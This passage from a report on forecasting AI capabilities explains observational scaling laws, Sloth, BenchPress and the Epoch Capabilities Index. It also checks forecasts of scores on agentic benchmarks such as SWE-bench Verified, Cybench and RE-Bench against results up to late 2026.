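| GSM8K, chain of thought | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought with voting | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Predictions from three components were more accurate than predictions from compute on every task, usually by a factor of two or more. The general factor (PC-1) alone was much less accurate. It was worse than compute at predicting word unscrambling, and its typical error on subtraction was 60 points. Much of the method's accuracy came from the second and third components, even though they account for only a small part of the variation between models.

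Adding a fourth component led to overfitting. It improved the fit to the weaker models on all six tasks but made the predictions for the stronger ones worse. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. The held-out models therefore influenced the method somewhat, and the errors in that column are probably a little too low.

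The subtraction formula also shows that the coefficients may explain little. Its largest weight, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a test of working out what pronouns refer to in several languages. A model that scores two points higher on XWinograd has twice the predicted odds of subtracting correctly, though there is no obvious reason for pronouns to matter so much to arithmetic. The formula reflects a pattern among the models of its time, which could easily fail to hold for models trained differently.

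Three components gave poor predictions (RMSE 0.31) for one of the additional tasks, which involved transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet. This was far better than predicting from compute (0.65) but no better than predicting from the number of parameters (0.30). Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task requires. The benchmarks could also miss the skills needed for a specialised dangerous capability.

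They also checked whether the results depended on where they divided weaker models from stronger ones. For each of the four tasks and two ways of ranking the models, they moved the dividing line so that the test set ranged from 60% of the models down to 5%. Predictions from three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute in seven of the eight comparisons, although one of the seven was nearly a tie. The exception was the Persian task with models ranked by compute, where the components' overall error was about twice as large.

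Compute was a fairly weak baseline in these tests because it used a single curve for all model families, despite their different efficiencies. Ruan and colleagues also fitted compute curves within single families, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's older OPT models. Each family's curve gave an accurate forecast on one of two tasks and missed on the other. They concluded that such a curve typically needs at least five models.

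### Forecasting the gain from better prompting

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to draw out its best performance. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain of thought, again leaving GSM8K out of the benchmarks behind the factors. For Llama 2 models, the two curves give these scores:

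| Compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% | 46 points |

The curves for chain of thought and direct answering have different slopes, so the benefit of chain of thought grows with capability. A tester who tried it only on the weakest models would have concluded that it was useless. A forecaster who treated the predicted direct-answer score as the model's full ability would have been 46 points too low at 10²⁴.

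Self-consistency, the voting method in the earlier table, samples five chains of thought and combines their final answers. Its fitted gain over a single sample was smaller, about 4 points at 10²³ and 11 points at 10²⁴.

Running a new evaluation on 47 models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for smaller sets whose factor scores were spread widely enough to fit the curve accurately. They found that 12 well-chosen models preserved most of the forecasting accuracy. Randomly chosen sets gave much less accurate forecasts, even with 20 models.

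### Predictions published in advance

Researchers who test a method on existing models can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it works. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of the time.

In the updated results, which include these models, forecasts from three components had an RMSE between 0.06 and 0.11 on the four BIG-Bench tasks, compared with 0.11 to 0.35 for forecasts from compute. The forecasts for GSM8K with direct answers were "a bit off" but still better than those from compute. The same set of formulas included some for tests of AI agents.

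This is stronger evidence than the backtests, because nobody could tune the formulas to models that did not exist yet. But it covers only about four months of progress. All 20 models were base models, so the check did not include the additional training in reasoning that has driven much of the progress since.

### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Observational scaling laws work only for models that already have benchmark scores. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict a large model's scores before its developer pays for the training run. Their method, also called Sloth, estimates each underlying skill from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

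skill = a + b × log N + c × log D + d × log N × log D

All families share the coefficients b, c and d. Only a, which represents how efficiently a family turns resources into skill, has a separate value for each family, so one small model from a family is enough to estimate it. In Ruan and colleagues' equations, families can differ in slope as well as starting point, so at least two models are needed.

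Sloth also separates N from D instead of combining them into one compute figure. When Maia Polo and colleagues fitted three skills, the one they named reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters (N), while the one they named knowledge depended strongly on both N and D. Two models with equal compute could therefore have different strengths. The labels are partly a matter of judgement, and the third skill, following instructions, was no longer recognisable when they fitted four skills.

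Sigmoids then convert the skills into benchmark scores, with an adjustable minimum score to account for guessing. In some versions, a small neural network learns from the data the shape of the curve, which can only rise.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included compute curves and an adapted version of PCA. An early version's predictions for larger models such as Llama 3 70B were within 3.5 percentage points on average. A variant without family-specific efficiency did nearly as well on some benchmarks, and it can make predictions for a family with no models yet.

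Sloth can also forecast the effect of repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 5% chance of success per try becomes a 64% chance of at least one success over 20 tries. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the per-try chance for each question in a mathematics test from the skills of seven models, then predicted how three larger models would improve with more attempts. They report accurate predictions for all three. For misuse, the chance of succeeding at least once over many tries can matter more than the score on a single try, at least where an attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

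The method needs N and D, which the developers of the most capable models usually keep secret. Outsiders can therefore apply it mainly to open models, while a developer could apply it to its own planned models. Maia Polo and colleagues also caution that the versions with a learned curve may extrapolate badly to models very different from those in the data.

### Predicting any missing score

The original observational scaling law relies on a nearly complete table, in which every model has scores on the same few benchmarks. Current tables are much emptier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, yet 76.7% of the cells in their table were empty. Their method, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing scores from whatever scores it has.

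BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits and puts every benchmark on a common scale. It then models each score as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset is high for models that do well in general, and the benchmark offset adjusts for differences between benchmarks. Each model also has two u values and each benchmark has two v values, whose products account for a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. To estimate the u and v values, the algorithm holds the v values fixed and solves for the u values by regression, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values converge. A small penalty on large values limits overfitting. The last step converts the predictions back into percentages.

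Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's known scores and compared predictions with the actual scores. They tested two versions of the observational scaling law on the same hidden scores. One version built its factors from the eight benchmarks with the most scores and filled in the remaining gaps. The other filled in the entire matrix first.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.6 points |
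| Observational scaling law, eight fullest benchmarks | 5.9 points |
| Observational scaling law, whole matrix filled in | 12.2 points |

The last version did worse than predicting the average score on each benchmark, which uses no information about the model and gave a median error of about 10 points. The version with eight benchmarks did reasonably well but ignored scores on all other benchmarks. Some benchmarks had scores from so few models that their separate regressions had more coefficients than data points.

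The comparison favours BenchPress because hiding scores at random tests how well a method fills gaps, usually with similar models still in the table. Forecasting a dangerous capability requires predicting a stronger model's performance from the results of weaker ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that observational scaling laws are better suited to that problem.

Another test of BenchPress was closer to forecasting. For each of 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1, BenchPress was fitted only to earlier models and then given a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on the unrevealed scores, because the revealed scores were counted as predictions with zero error. A model needed only 21 known scores to qualify, so with ten revealed, nearly half of its errors could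 be zero by definition.

A language model can also make these predictions. Given the scores of five similar models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when it was also given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it was not. It may have memorized some of the published results.

BenchPress can estimate how an existing model would score on a biology or hacking test it hasn't been given, if enough other models have scores on that test. It can't predict next year's models by itself, because it has no equation linking capability to time or compute. To predict those, a forecaster needs a capability scale that stays comparable from year to year and a trend on that scale to extrapolate.

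## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its trend over time

In the invented table of Models A to D, almost every score was the sigmoid of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible version of this rule to real scores:

score = sigmoid(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI uses the same formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public scale that it updates as new results come in.

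A benchmark's slope is steep when its questions are about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Scores climb more slowly when the questions range from trivial to very hard.

Each model has a single C, which has to account for its scores on mathematics, programming and everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but they wanted to see whether the simplest possible version would give informative results.

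The formula comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. It normally uses the result on every question, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would roughly double its influence, even though the data would be the same.

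### Fitting the scale

The dataset contains 1,324 scores, about seven for each of the 179 models. Epoch AI ran some of the 38 benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different models. If a model had several scores on a benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They excluded agents that developers had built for one specific benchmark, since their scores would be a misleading measure of general capability.

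The fit starts with every C and D at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. The fit uses no information about release dates, training compute or developers.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

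That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, or about one for every five scores. The fitted scores are typically within about 10 percentage points of the actual ones. The fit is better for benchmarks with more scores. The average R² is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25.

### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Suppose Model A had taken only the easy benchmark in the invented table and Model D only the hard one. Both scored 50%, so we would know that each model's capability matches its benchmark's difficulty, but not how far apart the two models are.

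Model C took both benchmarks and scored 98% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The logits of these scores are 3.9 and −2.0. With slopes of 1, Model C is therefore 3.9 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2.0 units below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark must be 5.9 units harder, which makes Model D 5.9 units more capable than Model A, close to the true gap of 6.

This link is fragile because it relies on a score close to 100%. The estimated gap would have been 5.5 if Model C had scored one point lower on the easy benchmark, and 6.6 if it had scored one point higher. The slopes are also unknown in practice, so a single connecting model isn't enough. This is why Ho and colleagues dropped models with three scores or fewer.

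The same thing happens with real models. These scores come from data Epoch AI published with an early version of the index. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | |
| o3-mini (high) | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 share no benchmark here, but GPT-4o mini connects school mathematics to competition problems, and o3-mini connects those to FrontierMath. The full dataset has many more such connections, and the algorithm uses them all at once.

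### Why the scale can keep going

PC-1 almost stopped rising for the invented Models E, F and G, although each was 2 units more capable than the last. If someone added a fourth benchmark with a difficulty of 7 and a slope of 1, the three models would score 12%, 50% and 88% on it, and the fit would correctly place them 2 units apart.

Adding a benchmark to PCA changes the whole scale, whereas in Ho and colleagues' model the new benchmark gets its own difficulty and slope. Scores from models evaluated on both the new benchmark and older ones place it on the existing scale. The estimates for older models may shift a little because the algorithm refits everything together, but WinoGrande still sets the zero and the unit.

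Saturated benchmarks also do less harm than in PCA. The sigmoid is flat at the top, so these benchmarks have little influence on the estimates for the strongest models, and harder benchmarks mainly determine how those models rank.

The scale has no maximum, but it needs a supply of hard benchmarks. If a model scored close to 100% on every benchmark, a much higher capability estimate would fit its scores almost equally well.

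### New benchmarks look harder than they are

Scores near zero cause the opposite problem. Suppose the best models all score about 2% on a new benchmark. This score fits a difficulty one unit above their capability with a slope of 4, but it also fits a difficulty two units above with a slope of 2. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the trend Ho and colleagues found, models will reach 50% after 22 months in the first case and more than three and a half years in the second.

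Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. These estimates also have the widest error bars. If one of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, overestimating its difficulty makes the predicted date for that capability too late.

Most scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were clustered near the bottom of the scale when Ho and colleagues fitted their model.

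### From capability to a forecast

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 3.20 and a slope of 3. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the number inside the sigmoid is 3 × (2.65 − 3.20) = −1.65, and GPT-5 should score 16%.

After a year of progress at 0.55 units, the best model has a capability of 3.20, equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and scores 50%. After another year, the best model scores 84%. The table also gives the forecasts for 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the ends of the trend's 95% confidence interval.

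| Years after GPT-5 | 0.45 units a year | 0.55 units a year | 0.67 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 74% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The three forecasts differ most in the middle of the curve. After three years all three are above 90%, so uncertainty about the trend has little effect on the predicted score by then. It affects the predicted dates more, since the benchmark reaches 50% after 15 months at the slowest rate and 10 months at the fastest.

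These ranges reflect only uncertainty in the trend. They would be wider if they also accounted for errors in the difficulty and slope, and for any tendency of models to be unusually good or bad at the task. Ho and colleagues recommend checking for such a tendency before using the scale to forecast an individual benchmark. If the benchmark depends on skills the general scale does not capture well, they suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better.

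### The trend

Ho and colleagues estimated the trend using only models released since 2023 that were the most capable available when they came out. Capability at this frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress.

The points lie close to a straight line even though the fit did not use dates. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast because it does not account for what drives progress.

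They did make a rough attempt to separate two of the drivers, using the relationship

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much capability a model gains from more training compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Llama models, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year. On these figures, better methods account for slightly more than half of the trend and extra compute for most of the rest.

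If developers stopped increasing training compute, progress might therefore slow to about 0.3 units a year. The invented benchmark would then take 22 months instead of 12 to reach 50%. This estimate is very uncertain, since the values of b for different Llama generations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

The trend was fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

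To check whether developers had inflated the trend by training for particular tests, they also compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size, so this is weak evidence of gaming.

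The choice of period mattered more. Including models from before 2023 lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. Sparse data for those years may explain the lower estimate, but a slower early trend could also mean that progress has sped up.

### The forecast that missed reasoning models

Ho and colleagues tested the method by extending the trend as if it were September 2024, and the forecast was too low for the following year. They had deliberately picked the worst possible moment to make a forecast. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that month, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

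They describe the underestimate as slight, but its size depends on where the line starts. In their table, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, has 1.81. A line through just these two models reaches 2.00 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. Their trend line was steeper, presumably because it also included weaker models from early 2023, but a forecaster in September 2024 could have defended either line.

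This error arose because developers found a new way to improve models, which changed the trend, though the capability scale had measured the models of the time well enough. Combining many benchmarks reduces measurement noise, but it can't predict a change in training methods.

### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues also fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, and estimated from the data that the break came in spring 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. Including data from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and reduced the speed-up to about 1.7-fold.

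The break in the trend in spring came several months before the first reasoning models, so progress may have started to speed up for some other reason, or the method may have dated the break too early. A forecaster also has to decide which rate to extend. At 0.689 units a year, the score on the invented benchmark reaches 60% instead of 50% after one year.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly the method would detect an acceleration. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and accelerated capability growth at a known date. The fitting procedure used only the scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

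They then simulated data with no acceleration, and the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that progress has accelerated, a positive result raises it to only about 40%, even if the method catches every real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

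### The public index

Epoch AI puts the public index on a more convenient scale by setting the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors determine the scale's zero and unit. An early version of the index had separate values for GPT-5's reasoning settings and used the medium setting as the anchor.

In Ho and colleagues' units, the two models are 0.84 apart (using GPT-5's high setting, which scored almost the same as medium on the early index). One unit therefore equals about 24 points, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year.

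The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it adds older ones to cover weaker models. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper included exam-style questions as well as tasks such as repairing software, operating a computer, understanding videos and writing stories. Scores on every benchmark must fall between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards that rate models by their wins against each other.

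Developers can publish only their models' best results, which would bias the index upwards. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

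| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row gives the number of points needed to go from 20% to 80%, which is the increase in the logit (2.77) divided by the slope. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, models take about two and a half years to make this gain on WeirdML but less than a year on ARC-AGI. If a test of a dangerous capability has a steep slope, there will be much less time between the first partial successes and reliable performance.

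### Epoch AI's revisions in 2026

Epoch AI revised the index more than once in 2026, so values published at different times are not strictly comparable.

The smallest changes to the index come from refitting it each time a new score is added, which can change a model's value even if its own scores stay the same. The news site ProPakistani reported a value of 161 for Claude Fable 5 when the model set a record in June, but its value is 162.5 in the table behind the trend that Epoch AI reported in September.

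Epoch AI made a larger change in March, when it stopped giving each setting of a model its own value. The index now uses a model's best result on each benchmark across all settings, according to the news site AIgazine. The value for OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 in the early version to 147 in the September table, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 142.5 at its highest listed setting to 146.9. New benchmarks and scores may explain part of these increases, but a forecaster who mixed the two versions could mistake the change in method for several months of progress.

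In November, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The formula for the expected score did not change. The new method estimates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution.

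The new method also treats errors differently. Least squares weights a 5-point miss the same anywhere on the curve. In the Bayesian model, scores vary less near 0 and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 points for AI models predicted to get 50%, they vary by only 2 points for those predicted to get 99%. The amount of noise can differ between benchmarks.

This allows comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it barely distorts comparisons between recent models.

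The Bayesian model can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the results depend on the value used for perfect scores. The logit of 99.9% is 6.9, while the logit of 99% is only 4.6. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises a model's estimated capability by 11 points if it has no other scores. Other scores will reduce the effect, but perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which determine the trend.

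### The latest values

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI in the September table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
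| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which easily includes GPT-5.5 Pro's value.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A straight line through the reasoning models that set records up to June gives about 168 for that date, so Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. The change of method explains little of this gap if it moved scores by only about a point. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they caution that this is a single data point.

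These values also allow a rough check of Ho and colleagues' forecast from 2025. Starting from GPT-5 and adding 0.55 units a year gives 161 for June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The same rate gives about 166 for November, 8 points below the record of 174. Even the top of their confidence interval, 0.67 units a year, gives only 170. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.20 and a slope of 3, the central forecast for November implies a score of 61%, while a model with an ECI of 174 should score about 80%.

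The trend was accurate for ten months and then too low. It was also too low in the test from September 2024. Two misses in the same direction suggest that a forecaster should allow more room for faster progress than the confidence interval does. The interval assumes that progress will continue along a straight line, and measures how precisely the past models determine that line.

### Are the intervals equal?

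Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is an assumption of the model. Replacing every capability value C with exp(C) and adjusting the formula to match would leave all the predicted scores unchanged but turn steady progress into exponential growth.

The essay *General capability* similarly argues that the roughly straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of task time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people, show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. It also argues that neither really measures AI capability.

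The sigmoid is a reasonable basis for spacing the models, since one simple curve fits many benchmarks at different points on the scale. But Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about equally well, and using that line would space the models somewhat differently.

The spacing of ECI scores doesn't change how models rank, but it affects forecasts because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. The best justification for extending a straight line on the ECI is that past progress has been roughly straight on it, at least between changes of pace.

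## How well the factors predicted agentic benchmark scores

Many dangerous capabilities involve acting as well as answering questions. To carry out a cyberattack, for example, a model has to run commands, read the output and correct its mistakes over many steps. Agentic benchmarks test this kind of work by giving a model tools and a task, such as repairing software. A factor estimated mainly from exam-style questions might predict scores on these benchmarks poorly.

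### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues tested their observational scaling law on two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They predicted a weighted average of task scores for AgentBench and the average success rate for AgentBoard.

The factors came from seven ordinary benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HumanEval. None of these is agentic, and only HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, is about coding. The models were open chat models such as Llama 2 and proprietary ones such as GPT-4. There was no comparison with training compute, because the developers of the proprietary models had not disclosed it.

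Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark and fitted the law to the rest. The predictions for the held-out models were accurate, even though those models scored more than ten points higher than the ones used for fitting.

The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. If one model makes up the top 10%, only about ten models had AgentBoard scores from which to estimate the law's five coefficients. The three correct predictions are encouraging, but two were for the same model, and they could partly be luck.

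HumanEval had a large fitted weight for both benchmarks. MMLU also had a substantial weight for AgentBench, as did GSM8K for AgentBoard. Ruan and colleagues concluded that programming ability is important for agents. The large weight on programming is more plausible than the one on pronouns in their formula for subtraction, although weights estimated from so few models are imprecise. The weights also imply that two models with the same score on the general factor, PC-1, would have different predicted benchmark scores if one was better at programming.

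### Forecasting from a release date

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for forecasting the capabilities of models that don't exist yet. The methods started from a model's release date or training compute instead of its benchmark scores.

Two of the methods have a single step, a sigmoid that goes directly from the date or the logarithm of compute to the benchmark score. The other four have two steps. A straight line first predicts a capability measure, and a sigmoid then converts it into a score:

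capability = c × date + d

score = sigmoid(e × capability + f)

The four combinations pair either the date or the logarithm of compute with one of two capability measures, PC-1 or an Elo rating.

Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and vote for the one they prefer. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of votes:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

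A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes. Nearly every prominent model has an Elo rating, and the ratings have no maximum. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what voters like, which may differ from ability.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those with a higher value than any earlier model. They focused on the frontier because the best model available determines which tasks AI can automate and which new risks it poses. They fitted the sigmoid to all models, assuming that capability relates to the score in the same way on and off the frontier.

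Substituting the first equation into the second gives

score = sigmoid(e × c × date + e × d + f)

The forecast is still a sigmoid in the date, as in the one-step method, so the capability measure can help only by bringing in more data to make the coefficients more accurate. Data from models that nobody has run on the target benchmark can help to estimate the capability trend, and data from models behind the frontier can help to estimate the sigmoid.

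### The backtest on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted the second, third and fourth groups in turn, after fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, ensures that every prediction is for models released after those used for fitting.

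The first test covered only the sigmoid, measuring how well it predicted a model's benchmark scores from the model's actual PC-1, Elo, compute or release date. For each prediction that used PC-1, it was calculated from the other benchmarks.

| Predictor | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The second test covered the whole forecast, from the date or compute to the score, and counted errors only for frontier models.

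| Capability measure | RMSE, starting from date | RMSE, starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step reduced the typical error of a date-based forecast from 12.5 percentage points to 8.2, and using Elo reduced it to 9.5. But an extra step does not always help, since the forecast from compute through Elo had the largest error of the six, at almost 20 points.

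Each group had few frontier models, so these figures are noisy. Some test windows were only two months long, so they are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over a year.

The six benchmarks tested instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. None was agentic, so when PC-1 predicted one of them well, it was predicting a non-agentic score from five other non-agentic scores.

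### The forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 code-repair problems from real software projects, and Cybench has hacking tasks from professional competitions. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches human experts. Scores can exceed 1, so Pimpale and colleagues set the top of the sigmoid at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable result.

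These forecasts used Elo instead of PC-1, although PC-1 had done better in the backtest. Almost all frontier models had Elo ratings, but many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. The R² between the two measures was 0.74, so about a quarter of the variation in one is not explained by the other. The forecasts therefore test the two-step method with an imperfect substitute for the general factor.

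Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for each of the first two benchmarks, because agentic scores depend heavily on elicitation. A model needs a scaffold, a program that supplies its tools and manages its steps. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models with their own simple scaffold, which provided a command line, Python and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added results from public leaderboards, where developers had often designed the scaffold for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

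The only forecast for RE-Bench was fitted to METR's scores for eight models. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, so this is closer to a low-elicitation forecast.

### What had happened by January 2026

Epoch AI collected the best scores at the end of 2025 to check the forecasts 421 people had made in a survey about AI progress that year. The same scores can be used to check Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts.

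| | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Median survey forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low. It placed models well below human experts, but the models outperformed the experts.

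The true gap on RE-Bench may be larger. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. METR's logs support this for the Claude model. When each attempt counts as either a success or a failure, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each succeeded 35% of the time, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*.

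The best comparison for the low-elicitation forecast of 54% is a recent model with a simple scaffold. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, which is 24 points above the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90% on the first two benchmarks and match the experts on RE-Bench.

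| Milestone | Forecast date | 95% interval | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Not reached |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Not reached |
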